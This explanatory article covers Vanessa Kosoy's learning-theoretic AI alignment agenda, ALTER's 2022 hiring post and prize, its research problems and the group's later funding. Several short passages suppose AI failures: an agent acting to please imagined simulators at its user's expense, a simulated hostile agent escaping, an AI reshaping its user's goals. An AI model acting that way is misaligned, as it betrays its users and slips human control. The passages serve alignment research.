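# Vanessa Kosoy and ALTER's calls for researchers on the learning-theoretic agenda for AI alignment, 2022–2026

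## The learning-theoretic agenda and the organisations that recruited for it

Vanessa Kosoy is a researcher in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. On 19 April 2022, Kosoy published *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, which advertised a full-time paid post at a new Israeli charity, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER). The successful candidate would work on open problems in the learning-theoretic agenda (LTA), Kosoy's programme for a mathematical theory of learning agents that researchers could use to prove an AI design safe.

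Kosoy uses "agent" to mean any system that has goals, learns a model of the world and uses that model to make long-term plans. People are agents in this sense, and the AI systems she worries about would be too. The LTA, which she first set out in 2018, belongs to a wider field called agent foundations, where researchers try to define agents mathematically and work out what they can and cannot do. Her tools come mostly from learning theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with how much data and computation it takes to learn something.

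### Why prove things about agents

Kosoy told the interviewer Will Petillo in December 2023 that debates about whether an AI design is safe come down to informal philosophical arguments with no firm basis. In her survey *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she proposes following the example of cryptography, where researchers prove that a protocol is secure if certain assumptions hold, so that the remaining doubt is about the assumptions. For AI, she wants a model in which one can prove that a design is aligned, plus a list of assumptions to check in the actual system. She grants that checking them is a large job in itself and may require physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

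Kosoy thinks testing alone is not enough, because a trend measured on today's systems may break down when the systems grow or developers switch to other algorithms, and without a theory nobody knows when it will fail. She compares this with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. A forecaster who had only the correlation would have no good answer to someone who blamed the warming on something else. *Learning Theory*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a narrower version of this argument. It says that a model can do well on the measure its developers used in training and still act unsafely in a different setting, so it is useful to understand what shapes the learning.

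It is less clear how a theorem would apply to a real AI system. Kosoy told Petillo that researchers might one day understand deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, well enough to combine it with a theory of agents, or might use the theory to design new algorithms. Failing both, they could build by analogy, as the designers of deep Q-learning did when they modelled it on a simpler algorithm that mathematicians can prove things about. That would be much weaker assurance of safety than the cryptographer has, because a proof about the simpler algorithm does not carry over to the one people run.

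### Environments, policies and regret

The LTA starts from AIXI, a model of an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. An *environment* is a rule that sets the probabilities of what the agent will observe next, including its reward, given everything it has done and observed so far. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action given the same history. A *prior* is the weight the agent gives each possible environment before observing anything. AIXI's prior covers every environment that a computer program could generate, with more weight on those that shorter programs can generate, and AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward under that prior. No computer can run AIXI, because some of the programs never halt and no general method can identify which ones.

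There is another difficulty with AIXI, which would remain on a computer of any power. An agent that does best on average over its prior may do badly in the one world it actually inhabits. Learning theorists therefore look at *regret*: the reward an agent loses by having to learn, compared with the best policy for the environment it is in. For an agent with policy π, over T steps in an environment μ,

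The regret of a policy π in an environment μ over T steps, written Regret(π, μ, T), is the highest expected reward that any policy can get in μ over T steps minus the expected reward of π in μ over the same T steps.

A regret bound is an upper limit on this quantity that holds for every environment in some class, so the agent does not need to know beforehand which of them it is in. The key property of a bound is how fast it grows with T. If it equals the square root of T, the agent loses at most 100 units of reward in its first 10,000 steps and at most 1,000 in its first million. The limit on its average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and keeps falling towards zero, and in that sense the agent has learned its environment.

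The speed of learning is especially relevant to alignment, because designers who want an AI to learn what people value need to know whether it will have enough evidence to do so in a practical amount of time. But a regret bound doesn't guarantee that the reward was worth pursuing, and an agent with low regret would pursue a badly chosen reward very effectively.

Bounds of this kind are also hard to obtain for anything like the real world. One obstacle is the *trap*, an irreversible change of state after which an agent can no longer do well. Suppose that in one environment action A leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and action B to a reward of 0, and that in a second environment the rewards are swapped. The agent can choose only once. Whatever probability it gives to choosing each action, it must expect to lose at least half the available reward in at least one of the environments,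 so no useful bound can cover both. Learning theorists usually assume that there are no traps, but Kosoy notes that this is false of any world where one can jump off a cliff.

Even without traps, an environment that is simple to describe can take very long to learn. Kosoy's example is a terminal that gives a reward only when the agent types the right password. An agent that knows a password of 20 random bits can type it in 20 keystrokes, while an agent that has to guess needs about half a million attempts on average. This rules out the naively hoped-for bound, in which regret grows only modestly with the length of the environment's description and the time needed to move between states.

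### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is one part of the LTA, though readers often mistake it for the whole, to Kosoy's regret. It is her answer to a different obstacle. Ordinary learning theory for agents mostly assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment. But the world is too complicated for an agent inside it to simulate, and it contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, the simulation never ends. An agent that learns about other learning agents may therefore give no weight to the true hypothesis about them, which theorists call the *grain-of-truth problem*.

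In infra-Bayesianism, an agent can work with a partial description. Its beliefs are *credal sets* (sets of probability distributions that the agent treats as possible) or generalisations of them, and it judges actions by their worst-case expected value. For example, an agent might know only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet that pays 1 on heads is then worth 0.3 in the worst case, and a bet that pays 1 on tails is worth 0.4, because the probability of tails is between 0.4 and 0.7. Given a choice between the two bets and a sure 0.45, the agent takes the 0.45.

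An ordinary Bayesian who maximises expected winnings would not do that. A Bayesian assigns heads a single probability p and so values the bets at p and 1 − p, one of which is always at least 0.5. The infra-Bayesian agent should also turn down the 0.45 if it can toss a fair coin of its own to choose between the bets, because its chance of winning is then 0.5 whatever the bias of the first coin.

In the full theory, a whole environment replaces the coin. A hypothesis fixes some features of the world and leaves others open, and the agent looks for the policy that does best when an imaginary opponent, whom Kosoy calls Murphy, settles the open ones as badly as possible for the agent. The theory also covers some puzzles that have troubled decision theorists, such as Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it foresees that the player will take that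 box and leave a second one holding a thousand dollars. The player cannot simulate a predictor that is simulating the player, but Kosoy has shown that an infra-Bayesian agent still acts optimally in problems of this type.

In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, Kosoy defends planning for the worst case. She argues that the AI systems to worry about are those that change the world a great deal, and that a system that relied on good luck would give up some of its influence. This is a decent argument against optimism, but it doesn't establish the worst-case rule that infra-Bayesian agents follow. By her own account it points to a broader family of rules, and even that is a conjecture.

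### Physicalism and Superimitation

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy published in November 2021, extends the theory to an agent that reasons about the physical world and about which computations run in it. AIXI's hypotheses are about its own actions and observations, so a theory counts as simple for AIXI if it gives a short account of what AIXI will see. Physicists' equations, by contrast, are short because they describe particles and fields, and would be far longer if they had to describe the colours falling on somebody's retina. A physicalist agent has hypotheses about the universe, in which it is one computation among others, and it can care about things it never observes. In the original version, the agent could not count it as bad that some computation was running, even a simulation of someone in pain, a restriction Kosoy herself called bizarre. She has since reported what seems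 to be a satisfactory way round it, and has renamed the framework Formal Computational Realism.

Physicalist Superimitation (later Computational Superimitation) is Kosoy's proposal for aligning an AI with these tools. Under each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would work out which computations are running, identify which of those are agents, and find its user among them by the tight causal loop between user and AI. Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with one person, each able to observe the other. It would then infer the user's goals from their reasoning as well as their outward behaviour, and choose the policy that serves those goals best on average over its hypotheses. It would infer the goals only from the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing what they want. Little of this has been formalised yet. In *The Learning-Theoretic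 Agenda* Kosoy calls the protocol informal, and part of her case for its safety is a conjecture that two physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly the same evidence will come to similar beliefs. She also says that the case for a theory of agents is much more robust than the case for this use of it.

### Kosoy, Manheim, ALTER and CORAL

Kosoy came to alignment from the software industry. She has a bachelor's degree in mathematics, worked for years on algorithms, mostly in computer vision, and had her own startup. Around 2013, after coming across papers on artificial general intelligence by Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, she began doing research in her free time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to take extinction by AI seriously, later began paying her for it, and support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, let her work on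 it full time. She is now a doctoral student at the Technion, a university in Haifa, where her work on the LTA is also her doctoral research.

David Manheim, ALTER's director, began setting up the charity in 2021. In his *ALTER Israel mid year 2022 update* (2022), he reported that it had incorporated in Israel and described its purpose broadly, as academic and policy work in the country on preventing catastrophic and existential risks. The first plans included a conference to introduce Israeli academics to AI safety. Kosoy sat on the board, and a separate grant from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to a cryptocurrency exchange, funded her research post. She later became ALTER's director of AI research, although the charity now works mainly on AI policy and standards, according to *ALTER Israel 2026 mid year update* (2026).

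The group that formed around Kosoy has gone by more than one name. As the *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, it had a fiscal sponsor, AshGro, a registered organisation that receives and manages money for projects with no legal body of their own. Kosoy managed the research, Manheim ran operations, and the project employed two researchers, Alex Appel and Gergely Szucs. The project also raised money as the *Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) Project*, and it kept the name CORAL. By mid-2025, according to *ALTER Israel mid 2025 semiannual update* (2025), the group was a separate organisation that still received some administrative help from ALTER, and Szucs had decided to leave.

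That left Kosoy, as research lead, and Appel, who writes online as "Diffractor" and has worked on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents. They are the whole team in Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal for money to hire a third researcher. In 2026 CORAL had enough funding of its own to last until about the end of 2027, but it was not quite separate from ALTER, because Kosoy's salary still came through the charity.

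### More researchers, and perhaps too little time

Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that adding people to an existing programme helps little. Kosoy thinks the LTA is an exception because so many of its problems can be worked on separately. For example, a mathematician can study traps without waiting for someone else to finish the theory of games between learning agents. Her 2023 survey lists eighteen numbered directions, most containing further questions, and in a later review of it she still counted more problems ready for work than competent people to work on them. Her argument is persuasive for the early stages. But by her own account, somebody will later have to merge the results into one theory, and most of the work on Superimitation has to wait until the foundations are much further along, so extra people would do less to shorten the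 later stages.

The most serious objection to the LTA is that it will come too late. After years of work on foundational theory, MIRI turned to outreach and policy because, Kosoy told Petillo, people there believed dangerous AI was too close for a theory to be ready. She disagreed. At the end of 2023 she expected several decades to pass before AI posed an existential risk, and thought forecasts of general AI within ten years "a little extreme". She also argued that policy could not replace theory, because regulation that slows AI down gives researchers more time, but somebody must still use that time to find out how to build a safe system.

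Her second answer does not depend on her forecast, but it does require a long enough delay, and the objectors can find some support on that point in her own writing. She wrote in 2023 that most of the work still lay ahead and that it was hard to say whether a solution would arrive in time. One of the later stages in her plan for Superimitation is a design that people could conceivably build if all work on AI capabilities stopped and they had a hundred years. Readers of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how it compares with plans to hand alignment research over to AI. One reviewer, who thought the agenda underrated, asked what large numbers of automated researchers would do, and suggested that solving Kosoy's problems might be one of their main tasks. Another reader replied that safety research built on AIXI was overrated as a way to reduce existential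 risk, compared with agendas that rely on automating research.

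## The April 2022 post: terms, requirements and research problems

ALTER wanted one full-time researcher to join Kosoy in 2022, working remotely from almost anywhere. *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* listed a salary of 60,000 to 180,000 US dollars a year, depending on the candidate's track record. The money came from the regranting programme of the FTX Future Fund; FTX collapsed in November 2022. The position was a job rather than an internship and had no end date. When a reader asked how long it would last, the reply was "Until we either solve AI alignment or the AI apocalypse comes", unless one side was unhappy or the money ran out.

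Candidates had to have proved original, non-trivial theorems. ALTER expected most of them to have a doctorate in theoretical computer science, mathematics or theoretical physics, but did not require one. The person hired could choose any of ten listed problems or propose another, if Kosoy thought it important enough to the agenda. They would have to get results with "minimal or no guidance", write them up and present them. ALTER would judge the work by its estimated effect on AI risk rather than by the usual academic measures. Nobody can measure the effect of a theorem on AI risk, so in practice this standard would have depended largely on Kosoy's judgement.

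### Who should apply

There was no fixed deadline. Kosoy would decide when to close applications based on their number and quality, and expected to keep them open for at least two weeks and at most six months. A successful candidate could take several months to finish other commitments before starting. The post did not describe any test or interview.

Much of the discussion below the post concerned whether ALTER could attract the people it wanted. ALTER based the salary range on what American academics of all ranks earn. The tentative answer to a question about the ideal hire was Maria-Florina Balcan or Constantinos Daskalakis, both prominent professors of computer science. One reader thought the pay was good enough that any academic would at least take the call, and might pass the problems on to students. Another replied that both professors probably earned about 200,000 dollars already,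 and had tenure and excellent graduate students. A third suggested hiring academics part-time, since the right person might achieve more in a few hours than a less suitable one would in a week. That seems sensible for a job that consists of proving theorems alone, but the advertised position stayed full-time.

ALTER encouraged people who were still studying, or could not work full-time, to apply anyway and explain their circumstances, because it might find another way to support them. But when a master's student with no original theorems asked whether to apply, ALTER replied that this position was for people "already able to contribute at a very high level", and offered to talk separately about training and where to look for funding. It advised another reader, who wanted to find out whether they could develop the skills, to work through Kosoy's series of posts on infra-Bayesianism and then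 help write exercises for it.

The post asked for the skills of a research mathematician, but Kosoy first advertised it to people who were already reading about AI risk. On the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, a reader pointed out that suitable mathematicians might never have heard of alignment and suggested advertising on mathjobs.org. Kosoy replied that knowledge of alignment was useful but not strictly necessary, and that she planned to advertise more widely later. She was waiting partly because she did not understand the academic job market and did not want to spend a lot of effort studying it just then.

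Some readers confused this job with one that MIRI had advertised a month earlier. In *Job Offering*, Abram Demski wanted someone to explain infra-Bayesianism, because several people he had talked to had given up on the existing posts. He had worked carefully through the first three himself and still could not apply the ideas with confidence. The job called for a good editor who could fully understand the mathematics, and who might write new introductions or help with a textbook. Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, passed the advertisement on to a chat server for category theorists on 24 March. MIRI did hire someone. ALTER's researcher, by contrast, would have to add to the theory.

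### Ten problems in a few lines each

The post described each problem in a sentence or two. It linked to Kosoy's 2018 article for background, with a warning that the article's open problems were out of date. Her full survey did not appear until 2023, so applicants had to piece together the meaning of a particular description from forum posts and comments.

Kosoy argues that such problems matter because, if people do not understand some basic aspect of agency, any AI they build will either lack it and probably be too weak to protect anyone, or have it for reasons they do not understand and probably be unsafe. This is a reason to want a complete theory, but it applies equally to every problem on the list, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

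### Defining intelligence and learning values

The first problem was to study a definition of intelligence based on the lengths of programs. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed scoring a policy by its expected reward under AIXI's prior. Their score depends heavily on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and its goal is always a reward signal. If the goal can vary, being ideal for some goal isn't enough to make a system intelligent, because a rock is ideal for the goal of behaving exactly like that rock.

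Kosoy's definition penalises complex goals and beliefs. For a given goal and set of prior beliefs, it takes the length of the shortest program that would do at least as well as the system by that goal and those beliefs, then subtracts the number of bits needed to describe the goal and beliefs. The system's intelligence is the largest difference that any choice of goal and beliefs can give. If a chess program's goal and beliefs take 2,000 bits to describe and no program shorter than 50,000 bits plays as well, its score is at least 48,000 bits. The rock's contrived goal takes about as many bits to describe as the rock's behaviour does, so the difference for that goal is about zero.

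The goal that gives the largest difference is a natural guess at what the system wants. The definition might help with alignment by letting an AI infer a person's goals in the same way. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that behaviour alone cannot reveal anyone's goals. Kosoy disagrees, because their argument relies on contrived goals that her definition penalises. But she has not proved that the inferred goal is stable. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its goal up to minor differences, and later added that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might hold. The inference is also presumably exact only for an ideal agent, which has no need of help. With a fallible person, the AI's mistakes about what they want could cancel out whatever it gains by pursuing it more skilfully.

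### Physicalism, logic and Turing reinforcement learning

Three of the problems extend infra-Bayesianism. The broadest was to work on any of the open questions in Kosoy's article on infra-Bayesian physicalism. These questions matter partly because of a possible failure of agents like AIXI, which put themselves at the centre of their hypotheses. A powerful agent of this kind may come to believe it is in a simulation, since simulators would have more reason to simulate somebody influential. It might then act to please the imagined simulators at its user's expense.

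Kosoy hopes that a physicalist AI's beliefs would not diverge from its user's in this way. Anyone who simulates what the AI sees must also simulate the user in front of it, so a physicalist user should take the simulation about as seriously as the AI does. Nobody has proved this, and it is unclear whether people are physicalist agents in the required sense. The simulators might also need only a copy of the user too crude for the real user to recognise as themselves.

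Infra-Bayesian logic is a language for writing partial hypotheses. Roughly, "and" keeps the probability distributions that two hypotheses share, and "or" includes both sets and the mixtures between them. If one hypothesis puts a coin's chance of heads between 0.3 and 0.6 and another puts it between 0.5 and 0.8, then "and" gives 0.5 to 0.6 and "or" gives 0.3 to 0.8. An infra-Bayesian agent could use such a language to favour hypotheses with short descriptions, as AIXI favours short programs. Kosoy also saw hints that some reasoning might be easier for a computer in this logic than in ordinary logic.

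The full version of the language does not yet have a consistent meaning. When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, a tiny change in two hypotheses can abruptly change the result of combining them with "and". *Infra-Bayesian logic*, a later article from the MATS programme, describes several attempts to fix this, none of which worked. A simpler version of the logic is fully defined, but it seems less natural for describing the environments an agent has to learn.

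In Turing reinforcement learning, which Kosoy now calls the theory of metacognitive agents, the agent can run programs and learn from their outputs as well as from the world. Suppose a few observations are enough to show that the world follows a certain short program, but the program is too slow to run when a decision is urgent. When it has time, the agent discovers that a longer but much faster program always gives the same answers. It can then use the longer program, which would have taken a huge number of observations to learn directly. The open problem is to prove that an agent can reliably use computation in place of observations in this way, and to determine how much of each it needs.

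An AI that reasons about its own computations might also improve its own learning algorithm, and a proof of safety would have to cover the improved version. If the AI is certain that computation never has side effects, it might also simulate a hostile agent that then escapes the simulation.

### Imperceptible rewards and quantilization

Learning theorists usually assume that an agent sees its reward at every step, but people often care about things they never see. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of a woman in Dominica who donates money to prevent malaria in Africa and will probably never meet anyone she saved. An AI that has to ask people whether it is doing well is in a similar position, since it cannot ask them constantly.

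Some rewards of this kind are impossible to learn. If two worlds look the same whatever the agent does but require different actions, the agent can never learn which actions to take. The article therefore considers only rewards that depend on something an experiment could detect, and proves that for each of them there is an experiment whose result is right on average. In its example, a robot must sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. The robot can see every ball clearly, but it has to weigh some to learn what its reward is.

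The article proves a regret bound for cases like the robot's, where the agent sees the whole state of the world, the experiments take a limited time on average and there are no traps. It leaves open what happens when part of the state is hidden. The theory is also hard to apply to a bodyguard robot that should step in front of a bullet, because it assumes that the agent acts and observes forever.

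Quantilization, an idea of Jessica Taylor's, limits how hard an AI optimizes. The AI starts from a distribution of reasonably safe actions, such as those a person might take, and chooses at random from the best 1% of it. This makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so an action that a person would take once in a million times comes up at most once in 10,000. This is useful if the designers have specified the reward badly, because the highest-scoring action may then be one that no sensible person would take.

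The guarantee gets much weaker when the AI applies the rule at every step. The factors of 100 multiply, so after three steps a particular sequence of actions can be a million times as likely as before. The AI could keep the factor at 100 by choosing among whole plans, but to rank them it must know how the world will respond. The post mentioned an existing theory for planning in a known environment, and the research problem was to develop one for an agent that still has to learn its environment.

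### Traps

The cost of a trap is easy to calculate. In world X, action *a* earns 0 for ever and action *b* earns 1 for ever, and in world Y the rewards are swapped. If the agent thinks the two equally likely and takes *a* with probability *p*, then over T steps

regret in X = *p*T, and regret in Y = (1 − *p*)T.

These add up to T whatever *p* is, so over 10,000 steps the regret in one of the worlds is at least 5,000. If the agent could switch actions later, it would try *a* once, see what it got and lose at most one unit.

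One response is to drop the guarantee for each world and require only the best average result, weighted by the agent's beliefs. This is called *Bayes-optimality*. If the agent thinks X is 90% likely, it should choose *b*, even though it will lose everything if the world is Y. Finding a policy close to the best average is also NP-hard, even for a few simple worlds, which means that no known method is fast in every case and most computer scientists believe none exists.

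The first research direction in the post was to consider only policies with a small memory. Such a policy has a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its action, and that state and the next observation determine its next state. With two possible actions and two possible observations, there are 5,832 ways to build a policy with three states, whereas an agent that can remember everything has 2 to the power of 1,023 deterministic policies over ten steps. The restriction greatly reduces the number of policies when there are few states, but with ten states there are about 10 to the power of 23, too many to try them all. The question is whether a more efficient method can find the best one.

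The second direction was to start from a policy the designers already know to be safe. Suppose there is a third action, *c*, that earns nothing for one step, reveals which world the agent is in and then lets it choose again. The agent takes *c* first and loses one unit. In general, the agent would explore using only actions it knows to be safe, learn that some others are safe, and then explore with those too. Theorists would compare it with the best policy that uses only safe actions it could have discovered. This standard is weaker than ordinary regret. If *c* revealed nothing, an agent that repeated *c* for ever would earn nothing and still meet the standard.

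A human adviser could supply some of the missing knowledge. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes an agent that consults an adviser to avoid every trap the adviser knows about. This doesn't protect it from traps the adviser doesn't know about, and a powerful AI may well get into situations that no adviser has seen before. The problem of traps matters more for alignment than most of the others on the list, because the disasters people fear from AI are irreversible and an AI cannot safely learn about them by trial and error.

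### Population games and the grain of truth

The grain-of-truth problem takes its name from a theorem by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. They considered players who repeatedly play the same game, each doing what seems best given its beliefs about the others. If every player gives some probability to whatever can happen, the players learn to predict one another, and their play approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can do better by changing strategy alone.

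That condition is very hard for a learning agent to meet. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent itself. As Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021), this makes the agent too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. An opponent of the same kind is also too big. One earlier solution gave all the agents a reflective oracle, an imaginary device for predicting one another. But there are many such oracles, and the solution works only if every agent uses the same one, as if one designer had built them all.

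An infra-Bayesian agent can use a hypothesis that only partly describes its opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can treat the other as Murphy, and according to Kosoy's survey, play then converges to a Nash equilibrium if each has a suitable hypothesis. Other games are harder. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which came after the post, argues that two infra-Bayesian players in a repeated game usually, but not always, reach an outcome that neither could improve without harming the other.

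The post proposed studying this in *population games*, where a large number of players meet in new random groups each round and almost never face the same opponent twice. A player then doesn't need to model what a particular opponent remembers. If the mix of behaviour in the population has settled down, even a simple learner can work out the best response to it, and the result is close to a Nash equilibrium. Kosoy could show that such settled states exist, but not that a population will reach one. In some evolutionary models of rock-paper-scissors, the population keeps cycling through the three moves. Ordinary Bayesian learners might also do well here because the population is so steady, in which case infra-Bayesianism would add little. The answer matters because AI systems will deal with people and with each other, and a proof about a single agent doesn't establish much about what happens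 when several learn at once.

### Antitraining

A theory of *antitraining* would explain how to teach an AI some subjects while keeping it ignorant of others. For example, a developer might want a model that can help design vaccines but not pathogens. The two subjects overlap, and nobody knows in general how much of one a model can learn without learning the other.

Kosoy's sketch of the problem uses an adversary to measure how ignorant the model is of a forbidden subject. The learner gets examples of the subject it should learn and the subject it should avoid, and it must eventually become accurate on the first. The adversary then gets the finished model and a few examples of the forbidden subject. The worse the best possible adversary does, the better the antitraining has worked. The adversary needs these examples because a model may contain the forbidden knowledge in a form that is useless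 until someone works out how to translate it.

Developers can also try to remove the unwanted material from the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering out individual tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads, produced models that responded better to refusal training than a model trained on unfiltered data. This is evidence against the worry that a model might need to know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse requests about it. But a model that refuses such requests may still contain the information, and Kosoy's problem requires a limit on what an adversary could recover from the model.

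### Algorithmic information theory and statistical learning

The remaining problem was to study the overlap between algorithmic information theory and statistical learning theory. The first measures the complexity of a single object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The second covers how much data a learner needs to choose well from a given set of hypotheses. The LTA needs both because its goal is agents that prefer simple explanations and have guarantees about how fast they learn.

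None of a real AI's hypotheses will ever be true, but there is one encouraging result about what a preference for simplicity can do in that situation. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that if every second digit of an endless binary sequence is 0, a predictor with a prior like AIXI's can learn to predict those digits even when no program can generate the rest. Kosoy wants to know whether this extends to patterns that hold only with some probability, to predictors with limited memory and to agents that act as well as predict.

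The same mathematics might help with the password problem, which is hard because the password is random and can't be worked out by reasoning. Algorithmic information theory has ways to separate the structured part of a description from the random part. Kosoy hopes for a regret bound that treats the two parts separately, requiring an agent to learn the structure quickly but allowing it much more time for details it can only guess.

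## The prize, the first hires and the loss of FTX funding, 2022–2025

ALTER gave the job to the mathematician Vadim Weinstein. In January 2023 ALTER wrote that he was working with Kosoy and that it was "excited about potential progress". But FTX had collapsed two months earlier, and ALTER was looking for other money to replace his grant. By June ALTER was recruiting someone else. It listed Weinstein's hiring under "Challenges and Missteps" as "not as successful as hoped". ALTER did not describe Weinstein's research in either update, or say when he left.

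Kosoy planned to give the next researcher more interaction and guidance, and to hire people only once she and ALTER understood their concrete research plans. The 2022 post had instead asked for someone who could work almost alone. That mathematician would have chosen a problem after taking the job, and a record of original theorems doesn't show that someone has an idea about traps or infra-Bayesian logic. Both changes seem sensible, but a single hire is little evidence for them, particularly because the funding for that hire disappeared within seven months of the advertisement.

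The FTX grant also caused trouble for the rest of the charity. ALTER stopped spending the money and kept it in a separate account, in case it had to go to people FTX had defrauded. Because of the grant, ALTER's Israeli bank barred it from receiving money from international organisations, which held up its other grants. ALTER had expected its money to last until the end of 2024, but now had enough only for 2023. Late in 2023 ALTER reported a settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate, under which it returned everything it had not spent or committed before the bankruptcy, roughly two-thirds of the initial grant. EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* gives the Future Fund's total as 320,000 dollars, so ALTER probably returned a little over 210,000.

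### The prize

In September 2022, ALTER announced a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the LTA submitted before 1 October 2023. Kosoy organised it mainly to find people to hire. The charity would consider any winning author who wanted a research job there, but it did not guarantee an offer.

The prize covered eight topics. It left out four of the ten problems in *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*: imperceptible rewards, quantilization, antitraining, and the overlap between algorithmic information theory and statistical learning. It listed formal models of value learning as a separate topic and added a set of conjectures relating *superrationality* to "thermodynamic" Nash equilibria, in which players choose partly at random. Superrationality is the idea that players who reason identically should cooperate, because each can expect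 the other to reach the same decision.

To win, an entry had to contain a new theorem that was difficult to prove, or a new and unexpected definition with "an array of natural properties". ALTER's examples of earlier results that would have qualified included two theorems about imperceptible rewards and the definition underlying infra-Bayesian physicalism, a definition that had started a branch of the agenda.

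Kosoy would choose three finalists, and four judges would then give each finalist 0 to 4 points. An entry needed at least 12 of the 16 possible points to win, so a single judge could not block one that received full marks from the other three. ALTER would announce the winner but keep the scores private. It excluded anyone it employed or supported, including Weinstein while he worked there.

Nobody won the prize. A reader later asked whether anyone had entered and was told that there had been "exactly one submission, which was judged insufficient to merit the prize". It probably came from a LessWrong user called Lorxus, since LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists a post titled "My submission to the ALTER Prize" from 30 September 2023, the last day for entries. Lorxus had published a long re-explanation of infra-Bayesianism two months earlier.

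Entering was risky for anyone who needed an income. An entrant might work unpaid for a year without any promise of supervision, and the whole prize was less than the lowest annual salary in the April post. Kosoy's full survey of the agenda came out in April 2023, when entrants had less than six months left. But ALTER also accepted work already submitted to journals or conferences, so a theorist already working on a topic such as traps could have entered with almost no extra work. None did, which suggests that few such people knew about the prize or thought their work would qualify. One forum reader who liked the idea wrote that they were "far from good enough" to contribute.

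A successful prize would have met one of the conditions Kosoy set after the first hire, because ALTER would have seen a finished piece of research before offering a job. It fitted the other condition less well, because Kosoy thought one advantage of the prize was that it would identify people who could work with minimal guidance, and by the summer of 2023 she was planning to give her next researcher more guidance. She did offer entrants some help. She was willing to comment on well-written proposals, and she and Alex Appel often answered technical questions on a chat server.

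### New money and a project in the United States

The first replacement for the FTX grant came from a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a random draw decides who directs it. By June 2023, ALTER had been promised enough to fund one researcher on the LTA. Later that year it received two overlapping grants totaling $339,900, with $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants for learning theory and mathematical alignment and $23,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

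At the end of 2023 ALTER described a new, independent programme in the United States under the fiscal sponsor AshGro, which would manage the donor-lottery money and fund learning-theory work outside Israel. ALTER gave no other reason for the arrangement. Trouble with the Israeli bank may have made an American sponsor more attractive, although ALTER had described that problem as largely resolved by June. One of the project's names, *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, was easy to confuse with the charity's.

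The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) then became a major funder through its Safeguarded AI programme, which supports research on mathematical guarantees of safety. At the end of 2024 ALTER said that AshGro held the contract and ALTER was a subcontractor. ALTER employed Kosoy and charged for a small amount of Manheim's time. It expected almost all its 2025 income to come from contracts with ARIA and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. It could spend this income on things its grants did not allow, such as a lobbyist for its campaign to add iodine to Israeli salt.

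In her later appeal for a third researcher, Kosoy said the group had spent about $400,000 in a year. That is more than the entire FTX grant, but the money came from five sources, two of which, MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, paid her directly.

### Gergely Szucs

The American project's first hire was Gergely Szucs, who joined in 2023. He had a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford and already knew the agenda. Under the name Yegreg, he had written about infra-Bayesian logic, and about quantum logic for a MATS research sprint. ALTER (2024) reported that by May 2024 the project had also hired Appel, who had worked with Kosoy for years. She could judge the research of both before paying them, which fits at least the second of her changes.

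When he joined, Szucs was finishing a project on infra-Bayesian physicalism and tentatively planned to work next on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents. The first project became *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which he published in the first half of 2024. It began with a question from Kosoy, who also contributed several of the core ideas.

Quantum mechanics is a hard test for a theory of which computations the physical world contains. In the textbook Copenhagen interpretation, a physical system is in a combination of possible states until someone measures it. It then collapses into one of them, with a probability given by the Born rule. This is enough to predict what an agent will see, but it is less helpful to an agent that cares about things it never observes. In the many-worlds interpretation, there is no collapse and every outcome happens in some branch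 of the universe, which makes it hard to explain why an observer should expect some outcomes more than others.

Szucs modelled an agent as a policy with a memory tape, inside a quantum system that never collapses. He assumed that each measurable quantity, taken alone, follows the Born rule, and left the correlations between quantities open. He needed credal sets, or a generalisation of them, because many joint distributions fit the same individual distributions. He then applied the *bridge transform*, the step in infra-Bayesian physicalism that turns beliefs about the physical world into beliefs about which computations run in it. The result describes which copies of the agent exist and what they have seen.

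In the model, more than one copy of the agent can exist, and the probability that a given history occurs can differ from the Copenhagen one, so the simplest hopes for the model were false. Szucs proved a looser connection to the Copenhagen interpretation. The highest probability the theory allows for no copy of the agent seeing an event is close to 0 if the event is very likely under the Copenhagen interpretation, and close to 1 if it is very unlikely. He also proved that the agent's losses under the two interpretations are related in the long run, provided it can always get from any state to any other. Without that condition, a single early step can affect every later loss, which is the problem of traps again.

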